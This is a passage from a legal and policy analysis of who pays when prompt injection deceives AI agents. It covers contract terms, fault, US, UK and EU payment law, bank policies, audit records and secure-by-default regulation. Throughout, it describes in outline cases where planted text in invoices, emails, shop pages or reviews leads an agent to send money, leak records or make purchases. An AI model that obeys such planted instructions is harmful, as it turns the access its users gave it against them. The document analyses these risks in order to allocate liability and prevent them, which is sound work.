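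Users may not get much better terms by choosing another product. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. All six disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance about performance or accuracy, even to paying customers. Loyal Agents, a project that compares the terms of AI products, also found that paying for a consumer subscription made little difference to who carried the risk. These findings weaken the usual defence of such clauses, that customers who dislike them can buy better terms elsewhere.

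### When the law overrides the terms

Consumers in Europe have more protection. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for losses that its breach caused or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Losses from prompt injection would probably count as foreseeable. But the Service terms, which make users responsible for their agents' transactions, take priority if the two documents conflict.

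A consumer could then invoke the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, under which a standard term does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at their expense. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test. Pandit and colleagues argue that AI companies' terms are potentially unfair, partly because they make users responsible for outputs without giving them control over how the model works. A court would have to judge each clause. It would probably accept a clause that makes users pay for an agent's purchases when they requested them, but the same clause looks much less fair when a fraudster chose the payee and the builder's safeguards failed.

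A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect, unless the supplier specifically told them about a shortcoming and they "expressly and separately" accepted it. One click on a long set of terms would not count as that kind of acceptance. But the directive mainly provides for repair, a lower price or cancellation, and leaves compensation for a lost payment to national law.

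The microbusiness owner whose agent paid a doctored invoice has less protection. For business use, an addendum to OpenAI's European terms restores the liability cap of $100 or a year's fees and places the contract under California law. Courts can strike out unreasonable liability limits in contracts between businesses under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, but the choice of foreign law may take the contract outside the Act.

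American courts usually enforce caps on financial losses, but they can refuse if a term is unconscionable, meaning roughly that the stronger party imposed a grossly one-sided bargain. California also forbids companies to use contracts to escape liability for their own fraud or deliberate harm. Disclaimers rarely defeat a product liability claim for personal injury, so they would be unlikely to block a claim by the user who took the wrong medicine. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise developers not to assume they are protected from liability, because the law has not settled how to divide it among developers, platforms and users.

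### How the user's fault reduces a claim

Most American states use comparative fault, which divides liability by percentage. If a jury puts 30 percent of the blame for a $1,000 loss on the user, the user recovers $700. A Florida jury divided the blame by percentage between Tesla and one of its drivers. Many states allow no recovery if the claimant bears more than half the fault, and a few, including Alabama and Maryland, still bar negligence claims by anyone who was even slightly at fault. British courts reduce the award by the share they consider fair.

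Users are not at fault merely because they failed to discover a defect. The builder has to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently, which is difficult when the planted text was invisible. A separate defence is that the user understood the particular danger and voluntarily accepted it, so a vague awareness that AI is unreliable should not be enough.

Makers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse. This can weaken another defense a builder may raise, that the user misused the agent, for instance by connecting it to a bank account against the advice on a help page. A company that advertises an agent for office work can expect customers to let it read work email, even if the help page advises against it.

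### Users and strangers

The arguments about warnings and contracts depend on the victim having chosen the agent. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) distinguishes people who voluntarily rely on an agent from people harmed by an agent they didn't choose. A doctor who uses AI to read scans belongs to the first group, and a patient who doesn't know about the software belongs to the second.

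Making voluntary users bear their own losses gives them a reason to rely on the agent only where it works well. In Shavell's model, perfectly informed users would buy the safer product, but Herbosch thinks agents are too unpredictable for anyone to inform users that well. Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for developers, reduced when users are careless. He would expect more care from users as they receive better information.

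That gives developers a reason to explain their products, but it could also reward them for piling up warnings. Information should increase the user's share of responsibility only if the user can act on it. If the microbusiness owner is told that a supplier's account number has changed, the owner has a reason to call the supplier. A general warning that hidden instructions exist does not help the owner find one in an invoice.

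Strangers have a stronger claim than the user does. Suppose a planted email gets a bookkeeper's agent to send a client's tax records to a thief. The client could not have prevented this, so Herbosch would allow a claim against both the developer and the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper's liability would depend on how much care was reasonable. Businesses can already be liable to people outside the business for what their AI does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer C$812.02 after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares.

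The client never agreed to the builder's terms, so the liability cap does not apply to the client. But OpenAI's terms also require business users to indemnify the company, meaning they cover its costs when third parties sue over their use of the product. If a court enforced that clause, the client could win damages from the builder, and the builder could recover them from the bookkeeper. This would defeat Herbosch's reason for holding both liable, which is to make both take care.

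### The cloud industry's division of labour

Cloud providers and their business customers had a similar dispute, which the industry settled with the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, hardware and basic software, and customers secure their own data, accounts and settings. Customers who rent bare servers have more to secure than those who use a finished application. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) reports that early customers often thought the provider was protecting everything.

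*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (Security Boulevard, April 2026) called for the AI industry to copy this model. The writer's company had reported flaws in several AI tools, and vendors "almost universally" replied that problems such as prompt injection were outside their security programmes. For AI browsers, the article proposes that vendors enforce permissions and isolate risky code, while customers vet extensions and manage connections to other software.

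In May, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a detailed version, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which aims to give every component exactly one accountable party. For example, if a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data, the model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and the cloud platform for containing the damage. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and access controls, and the business running the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach.

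This is a sensible way to organise repairs, but it doesn't show how much each failure contributed to the loss. A cloud customer who leaves a storage folder open to the public has plainly failed at one of the customer's listed tasks, but a planted instruction passes through every layer, and any of the four parties might have stopped it.

Prompt injection also makes it harder to separate the user's input from everyone else's. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for whatever the user types or supplies. In a finished application, it makes the developer accountable for documents the software retrieves. So the microbusiness owner would seem to be accountable for a doctored invoice that the owner pastes into a chat, but the developer is accountable if the agent opens the same invoice in the inbox. The owner can't see the hidden text in either case. For platforms on which customers build their own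 agents, CoSAI lists accountability for retrieved documents as "Shared", despite the rule about one accountable party.

CoSAI says that its framework does not assign legal liability, which it leaves to laws and contracts. Frameworks for allocating responsibility differ on how much should stay with the customer. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) says responsibility moves from end users towards developers and platforms as agents act more independently. A month later, Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) proposed an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything an agent does. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* compares the AI user to a driver, who must operate the car safely. The comparison suits a user who gives reckless instructions better than one whose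 agent reads invisible text, because the second user, unlike a driver, cannot see the hazard.

### Three users who might be at fault

Suppose the agent tells the microbusiness owner that an invoice has new bank details and suggests calling the supplier. The owner approves the £900 payment without calling. In the earlier worked example, one such alert in 157 was genuine, so the expected loss from not calling is about £5.70. If a call takes £2 worth of time and would expose the fraud, skipping it is careless under the Hand formula.

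The owner should therefore bear a large share of this loss, but not necessarily all of it. If the alert had said only "Please confirm this payment", or had appeared among dozens of routine requests, much of the fault would be the builder's. *Martinez* also shows that someone who ignores a specific warning may still have a claim if a safer design was available, such as holding the payment until someone had confirmed the new account.

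If the owner saw only a setup notice saying that agents may be vulnerable to malicious content, and clicked "Continue", that click is weak evidence of fault. The notice didn't identify any suspicious payment, and it left the owner no precaution except giving up the product or checking everything. In the worked example, checking every payment cost the owner more than the loss it prevented. The builder might still win under the contract, particularly against a business, but because of the liability cap rather than anything the owner did wrong.

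The hardest case is a user who turns off a protection. Claude in Chrome has a "Skip all approvals" mode in which, according to the permissions guide, "nothing checks its actions automatically". The guide tells people to use it only when they completely trust everything involved in the task. If the user whose agent deleted the family photos had chosen this mode, they would have deliberately given up a safer default after a specific warning, which would be good evidence of fault.

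The builder would still have to show that the choice made a difference. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks with its probes on still succeeded more than a fifth as often as with them off. Those probes differ from the browser agent's checks, but the builder's logs could help show whether the missing check would have caught the note.

What the user thought the switch did also matters. The guide says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but elsewhere it says that permanent deletions need explicit permission in every mode. Someone who relied on the second statement did not knowingly risk the photos. A business customer who switches off a safeguard may also lose contractual protection. OpenAI promises to cover some customers against copyright claims over its models' output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. That wording treats ignoring a safeguard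 the same as disabling it, but a court dividing fault could assign them quite different percentages.

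## Who bears the loss when a deceived agent pays

A user whose agent has sent money to a fraudster will usually call the bank before calling a lawyer. Payment law deals directly with lost money, so the economic loss rule does not bar the claim, and the user does not have to prove that the agent was defective. The outcome depends mostly on whether the user authorised the payment. Lawmakers wrote the rules on authorisation with stolen cards and untrustworthy relatives in mind, and those rules fit agents badly.

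### Unauthorised transfers from American bank accounts

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) describes the limits on how much of such a loss a bank can leave with its customer. Customers who report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it bear at most $50. Those who take longer, but report within 60 days of the bank sending the relevant statement, bear at most $500. Those who report later still also bear the full amount of any transfers after the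 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented. If no card or password was lost or stolen, a customer who reports within the 60 days bears nothing.

Suppose a planted email gets an agent to send a fraudster $300 on the 15th of every month from January, and the law treats these transfers as unauthorised and as not involving a lost or stolen password. The bank sends its first statement on 31 January, and the user reports the problem on 20 June. The 60-day reporting period ends on 1 April, so the bank refunds the first three payments, or $900. The user bears the other $900 if the bank can show that an earlier report would have stopped those payments. Users therefore have a reason to read their statements, but they don't have to spot the deception as it happens.

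The limits apply even to careless customers. Benton notes that a bank cannot hold a customer liable for more because they wrote their PIN on their debit card, and that no agreement can raise the limits. By statute, the bank must also prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

### When the customer has shared access

These protections have a large exception. If a consumer gives someone a card, password or other means of access, that person's transfers generally count as authorised. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives access to someone such as a family member or co-worker is fully liable even for transfers that exceed that person's authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

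The exception does not apply to a thief who obtains the password by fraud. A customer who reads out a password to a caller posing as the bank is therefore protected, but one whose agent obeys a planted email may not be. Carelessness cannot explain the difference, since the customer on the phone had a chance to become suspicious, while the agent's user could not see the planted text.

The better explanation is that a customer can decide whether to trust a daughter or a co-worker, while the bank cannot choose its customers' helpers or know what they have been told to do. This reasoning is weaker for an AI agent, because the customer has little idea how it fails and the builder knows much more about this.

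Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm briefing from June 2026, treats the dispute between user and bank as "largely settled". It holds users who hand credentials to a third party, human or AI, responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank to stop accepting that party's instructions or the bank broke its own security procedures. By contrast, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, finds that the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to agents and warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

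### Whether software can be a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so the user, the builder or the fraudster must have initiated the transfer.

Banks can make two arguments for putting the loss on the user. The first is that the user gave the password to the builder, which as a company is legally a person, and that the builder's agent exceeded its authority. The second is that an agent is a tool like a web browser, so the user made the transfer.

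The user can reply that the fraudster used the tool, and that the fraudster is a person who had no authority and never received the password from the user. If a thief broke into a customer's computer, stole the bank password and emptied the account, the bank would have to refund the money, and planting text could be seen as another way of taking over the customer's software. The comparison is imperfect because the fraudster never obtains the password and only influences something that already has access. That is much like deceiving a trusted co-worker, and the customer would normally bear that loss.

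The user's argument is strongest if they asked only for a summary of the inbox and a planted email triggered a $500 transfer, because the user never started a payment and the fraudster looks like the one who initiated it. If the user asked the agent to pay the electricity bill and planted text changed the account number, the user started a payment and the fraudster redirected it. The bank probably has the better argument there, based on the commentary about co-workers. A user whose agent bought from a fake shop has the weakest claim, because Regulation E would not protect someone who had paid the same shop by hand. No American court appears to have ruled on any of these cases.

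Some builders could owe refunds themselves. Regulation E also covers companies that hold no accounts but issue a means of access and agree to provide transfers. Federal regulators have applied it to payment apps on this basis. It might also cover a builder that gives users a wallet for their agent to spend from, but probably not one whose agent clicks through the bank's own website.

### Credit cards

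Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is authorised if the person had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A person has apparent authority when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the person may use the card. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

*Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) supports that view. A company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for its executives' flights, but the pilot also charged about $89,000 for charter flights. The Second Circuit held the company liable because it had given the pilot apparent authority to use the card by handing it over.

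But a seller who planted the instruction cannot reasonably believe that the user authorised the purchase, so that seller should not be able to rely on apparent authority. A user deceived by the seller therefore has a better argument under Regulation Z than a user whose agent misunderstood the task.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that they did not accept, even if they authorised the purchase. Someone whose agent bought shoes from a fake shop by credit card can ask for the money back because the shoes never arrived. This claim does not depend on whether the agent was a person or what authority it had.

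| What happened | Bank account (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A thief tricks the user into revealing a password or card number | Protected, with a $50 limit if reported promptly | Protected, with a $50 limit |
| A planted email redirects a bill payment | Probably the user's loss | Disputed, but a stronger claim if the payee planted the email |
| The agent pays a fake shop and nothing arrives | Probably the user's loss, unless a card network's rules help | Refund for non-delivery |
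| The agent misses a pre-ticked extra | Not normally unauthorised | Depends on whether the user accepted the extra |

The method of payment can therefore matter more than who was deceived. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the cost of a successful card dispute, and that customers who merely dislike what their agent bought have an incentive to claim there was a problem with the goods. Merchants may respond by refusing to deal with agents.

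Agents may also choose payment methods that give users less protection. The major card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorised transactions, and fund such benefits with merchant fees. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents seeking lower prices may use newer payment systems, including ones based on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value), which might not offer the same protection. Its members earn money from cards, so they have an interest in this warning. But the danger is real, because a user who asks for the cheapest shoes could unknowingly give up a right to a refund.

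### American businesses

Regulation E covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes, so it would not help a microbusiness. Most business transfers are governed by state law through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. As Goodwin explains, if the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if it was unauthorised.

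In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that a bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. Thieves had used a building company's stolen credentials to transfer about $589,000. The bank's system flagged the transfers as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank checked them or told the company.

*Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) is closer to the doctored invoice. A fraudster posing as a steel supplier emailed Studco new bank details, and its staff sent about $559,000 to an account whose name did not match the supplier's. The Fourth Circuit held that the credit union that received the money was not liable because it did not actually know about the mismatch. A business whose agent made the same mistake would probably not be treated better than Studco. It might be better protected if it paid by credit card,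 since the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use generally applies to business cards too.

### The planted invoice in Britain

British law offers the microbusiness owner two possible routes to a refund, and RUSI applies both to the invoice example. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer did not consent to. But customers can consent to payments in advance, without approving each one. The bank can therefore argue that the owner consented by letting the agent pay invoices below £1,000.

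The owner can argue that permission to pay a supplier does not cover paying whoever a planted instruction names. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider authority to choose recipients, and finds the rules unclear about which one a customer grants when setting up an agent. An owner who wrote "pay my usual suppliers at the accounts on file" would have a stronger case than one who wrote "deal with my invoices". It seems odd for responsibility for the £900 to depend on that wording, particularly as the builder often supplies the setup screen.

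Under the regulations, a customer must consent in the form agreed with the bank, which slightly favours the bank if the agent used the correct credentials. But a record that someone used those credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's own clear instruction, even if a fraudster has deceived the customer. But when someone else gives the instruction on the customer's behalf, and the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that person lacks authority, the bank must check first. If courts treated an AI agent like a human representative, a bank that ignored obvious warning signs might be liable. In the invoice case, though, the bank sees no such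 signs, only an ordinary payment of £900.

The other route is the mandatory reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, small charities and microenterprises for most such payments within the UK, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100, so the owner would get at least £800 back.

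The second route requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and the rules don't make clear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. RUSI concludes that the payment may not qualify for the first route because it was authorised, or for the second because the fraudster deceived software rather than a person.

A bank would struggle to justify rejecting both claims, because it would be treating the agent's decision as the owner's when deciding whether the owner consented, but not when deciding whether a fraudster deceived the owner. If the microbusiness is a company, it can only be deceived through someone or something acting for it. The scheme would presumably cover a company whose bookkeeper believed the invoice, and there is little reason to refuse one that uses an agent for the same job.

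English criminal law once had a similar problem, because courts doubted that anyone could deceive a machine. Parliament solved it in the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false representations submitted to a system or device, whether or not a human is involved. A provision like this in the reimbursement rules would settle the invoice case.

Even then, the bank could refuse a claim if the customer had been grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring its warnings. British banks generally check whether the payee's name matches the account before a new transfer. If the check finds a mismatch, the agent may be the only one to see the warning. A bank could argue that the owner is responsible for what the agent ignored, and the owner could reply that a warning no person saw is poor evidence of gross negligence. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides small businesses' complaints about banks free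 of charge, may well have to decide this question before a court does.

### The European Union's payment reforms

EU countries have similar rules on unauthorised payments, under a 2015 directive (PSD2), but no general counterpart to Britain's APP scheme. An owner in the EU would therefore depend mainly on showing that the redirected payment went beyond the consent given to the agent.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to replace PSD2 with a new directive, PSD3, and a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. *Liability Moves Upstream* (2025), a bulletin from the fraud-prevention company ThreatMark, calls the agreement a landmark. The regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026.

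Under the agreement, banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone impersonating the bank, provided the customers reported the fraud to the police and the bank. Online platforms could have to compensate banks if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The refund rule would not help the owner, because the planted invoice appears to come from a supplier rather than the bank. The platform rule could matter for fake shops that advertise on platforms.

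European law also has a model for dividing the loss between a bank and a company that starts payments from accounts held at that bank. Under PSD2 and the British regulations based on it, such a company is a payment initiation service and normally needs a licence. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first. If the service was responsible, it must then compensate the bank. The service has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated and that nothing went wrong in the part of the process it controlled.

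An agent that pays invoices by bank transfer seems to fit this description fairly well. The arrangement would spare the owner an argument between two companies and give the builder a reason to prevent the loss. But it applies only once somebody has decided that the payment was unauthorised. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, also asks whether payment firms can ensure that an agent's payments match the payer's instructions.

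### Wells Fargo's terms

Some American banks are addressing these questions in their customer agreements before courts settle them. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank also reserves the right to block such tools.

Under its full terms, Wells Fargo deems an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", and warns in capitals that customers use agents at their own risk (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), relaying a Wired report, adds that customers are liable even if the agent misunderstands them or exceeds its limits, unless a statutory consumer protection applies. The bank accepts no duty to check whether an instruction is valid.

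Much of this extends Wells Fargo's earlier rules for human helpers. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for all their delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. The November terms put software in the position of a trusted employee, although an employee can notice an odd invoice and call the supplier.

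For consumers, the clause may change less than it appears to. If a transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E, a contract cannot raise the customer's liability above the legal limit. If the customer authorised the transfer, the bank does not need the clause to avoid liability. The clause matters more for business accounts, where the parties have more freedom to divide the risk. It may also deter consumers who read "AT YOUR OWN RISK" from claiming refunds they are owed.

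Customers who discover a problem should quickly tell the bank that they have withdrawn the agent's access. Transfers made after that notice no longer count as authorised under the exception for shared access. Changing the password as well would be sensible.

### The banks' blocks and principles

Other banks have restricted or blocked outside agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, though some services can still read account information. In October, Bank of America said it would limit agents' access while it worked out who was ultimately liable for their payments. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan is blocking outside agents until its own protective tools are ready.

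A block is a cheap way to prevent losses, but the banks have another reason to want one. Meta launched its Muse assistant in September, and banks fear that such assistants will move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3 percent on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. The banks' concern about fraud may still be sincere, but their interest in keeping these deposits is a reason to be sceptical that a complete block is the cheapest way to prevent fraud.

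The blocks also fail to stop every agent. In late October, PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) relayed reports that large banks were finding and removing agents already active in customers' accounts. The Korea Daily reports that Citi also changed its terms to treat transactions by agents that get through as approved by the customer. In the same article, Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, argues that AI developers should be responsible for transactions that go wrong. Together, the banks' terms and the builders' terms leave the user with most of the loss.

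American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a middle course at the brokerage Robinhood, which lets customers keep an agent's money in a separate account with spending limits and a switch that shuts the agent off. Robinhood still puts the risk on the customer, but the customer can lose only the money in that account.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that in September six banks called for each purchase to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, names Bank of America and Capital One among the large banks that published principles that month, and notes that other payment companies were already moving ahead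 with the technology.

Regulators have given less guidance. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the October blocks. They may be less happy with the new terms. PYMNTS said on 7 December, in *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), that regulators were reportedly examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. The two reactions are compatible because a liability clause only shifts a loss that a block can prevent.

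### American Express's protection

American Express has gone further than the banks by offering to pay for some agents' mistakes. Its spring 2026 web page, *The next generation of commerce*, describes a planned protection for the company's US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it a record of what the cardholder approved. If the purchase deviates from that record, American Express will cover the full charge and other reasonable direct costs, but the cardholder must first try to return the purchase where possible.

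The terms do not mention deception by a seller. Whether the protection applies seems to depend on whether the deception made the agent deviate from what the cardholder approved. Suppose a cardholder approves a flight for up to $300 with no extras, and the agent buys insurance because it misses a pre-ticked box. The cardholder did not approve the insurance, so the protection should apply. If the cardholder approves size 9 black shoes for under $200 and the agent orders exactly those from a fake shop, the agent may have made no error under the terms. The cardholder would then have to use the ordinary dispute process for goods that never arrive.

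American Express may also reject claims when the request was subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" product. That may exclude some of the tasks where agents are easiest to deceive, such as the open-ended ones in DECEPTICON. The exclusion makes sense for a company that has to verify claims, but it leaves users unprotected when they delegate judgement, which is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

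### What the records can prove

Both the six banks' proposal and American Express's protection depend on a reliable record of what the user wanted. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) shows why such records are hard to assemble. In its example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

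The article proposes that the provider turn the request into limits that other companies can enforce, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts. The provider would then sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task. The retailer and payment company could check the limits before each action, and everyone could detect later changes to the records.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" that can record the limits a user sets in advance or the exact basket the user approves. In a dispute, these mandates can help show what information each party had.

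For the planted invoice, a mandate that allowed payments only to existing suppliers at verified accounts would be strong evidence that the owner had not consented to the transfer. Better still, the payment company could refuse the transfer automatically. A mandate to settle any invoice below £1,000 would instead help the bank argue that the owner had consented. If the owner had personally approved a basket from a fake shop, the record would prove the approval without revealing the deception. Good records make a liability rule easier to apply, but they don't determine what the rule should be.

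The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. But Fortune notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

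### Cancelling a purchase made by a deceived agent

A user can also try to undo the purchase itself. This is of little use against a fake shop that has vanished.

A user cannot get out of a contract simply because no human looked at it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form contracts without human review. But the ordinary defences still apply, and under both American and English law, a party can generally cancel a contract if the other side's misrepresentation induced them to enter it.

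A seller might offer the weak-looking defense that nobody believed the false statement because only software read it. A lie told to a human representative counts as a lie to the person they represent, and a seller who wants the agent's acceptance to bind the user should have to accept that deceiving the agent affects the user too. A seller who planted an instruction also knows that the user never agreed to it, so the seller has no honest expectation for the law to protect.

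The best-known case about contracts between programs, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), concerned an honest mistake. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for about 250 times its market price. The Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the trades. Because the program only followed its programmer's instructions, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing it, and found no intention to exploit a mistake. That method doesn't work well for a language model, because no programmer decided in advance how it would respond to a particular shop. But when a seller sets out to deceive an agent, the court can look at the seller's knowledge instead.

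Consumers in Europe do not need to prove a misrepresentation to get their money back for pre-ticked extras. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a seller must get express consent to any extra payment, and must refund the consumer if it used a pre-ticked box instead. In *ebookers.com* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar rule on air fares to travel insurance that a booking site had added by default. It should not matter whether a hurried person or an agent failed to untick the box, since neither gave express consent. American transport rules also forbid automatically adding optional extras to air tickets, but they rely mainly on the government for enforcement.

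European and British consumers can also cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. This right covers many bad purchases by agents, though not flights or goods made to order, and the consumer may have to pay for the return. The United States has no general equivalent.

The user's position is weakest when the seller is innocent. Suppose a manufacturer plants an instruction in a product review telling agents to buy its headphones, and an agent buys them from an honest shop. Under American contract law, the buyer generally cannot cancel because of a third party's deception if the shop acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the deception and has already sent the goods. A British buyer could still return the headphones within 14 days, but an American buyer would depend on the shop's returns policy or on a claim against the manufacturer or the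 agent's builder.

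## Secure-by-default rules for agents

Refunds, lawsuits and cancelled purchases come only after an agent has spent the money. Regulators can act earlier by requiring builders to sell agents with protective settings already on. The microbusiness owner's agent would then come with a check on new bank details, even if the owner would not have thought to add one.

### Default, design and liability

A product is secure by default if it protects customers from common attacks as soon as they start using it. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies, describes such products as "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without additional charge". It compares the protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

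Secure by design, a broader idea, means that the manufacturer considers likely attacks before development starts and builds the product to resist them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of CaMeL, which turns a user's request into code in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text from a stranger's email cannot become a command unnoticed. This protection is built into how the agent works, so users don't have to find a setting to turn it on.

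A product can have one quality without the other. A builder might write an excellent check on new bank details but ship it switched off. Another might ship an agent that is cautious only because of one line in the model's instructions, which a planted email could override.

Both ideas differ from liability after a loss. A builder can break a rule about default settings before anyone loses money, and a regulator can order a repair without tracing a particular loss. But a builder that obeys the rule does not have to repay the victims of attacks that get through. Breaking the rule can, however, help show that the agent was defective.

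Many products come with a "hardening guide", a list of things customers must do to make the product safe. CISA wants manufacturers to replace it with a "loosening guide", which explains what customers may relax and the risks of doing so. OpenAI's terms work like a hardening guide because they tell users to set appropriate limits for their agents. With a loosening guide, the agent would start with strict limits, and the guide would explain, for example, that allowing payments to new accounts without approval could let a forged invoice empty the user's balance.

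### American policy since 2023

On 2 March 2023 the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy. CISA quotes its statement that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". SecurityWeek's *CISA Introduces Secure-by-design and Secure-by-default Development Principles* describes one of the strategy's aims as shifting liability from users to the companies that develop products. CISA issued its secure-by-default guidance six weeks later, and in 2024 it invited software companies to sign a voluntary pledge. Congress never passed the liability law the strategy called for.

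The Trump administration has kept much of the advice but dropped some of the measures to enforce it. An executive order in June 2025 cancelled a plan to require federal software suppliers to send CISA proof of secure development, but kept the government's work on development standards. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring agencies to collect security declarations from their suppliers, and left the decision to each agency. CISA still publishes its Secure by Design material. In May 2026 it also co-wrote guidance on agents, which its acting director, Nick Andersen, linked to President Trump's cyber strategy, according to TechNation. American builders who ignore the principle therefore put their government contracts at less risk than they would have in 2024.

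### Binding rules in the EU and UK

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. The main exception is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Products must also record relevant internal activity, and users can opt out of this too.

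The duty on default settings, like most of the others, does not apply until 11 December 2027. Regulators will then be able to fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security requirements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have already had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

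The reporting duty may already apply to attacks on agents. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and susceptibility to planted instructions seems to fit. If it does, a builder that learns of a successful attack on its agent may have only a day to report it. But the system is designed for flaws that a manufacturer can find and patch, and every language model is susceptible to planted instructions to some degree.

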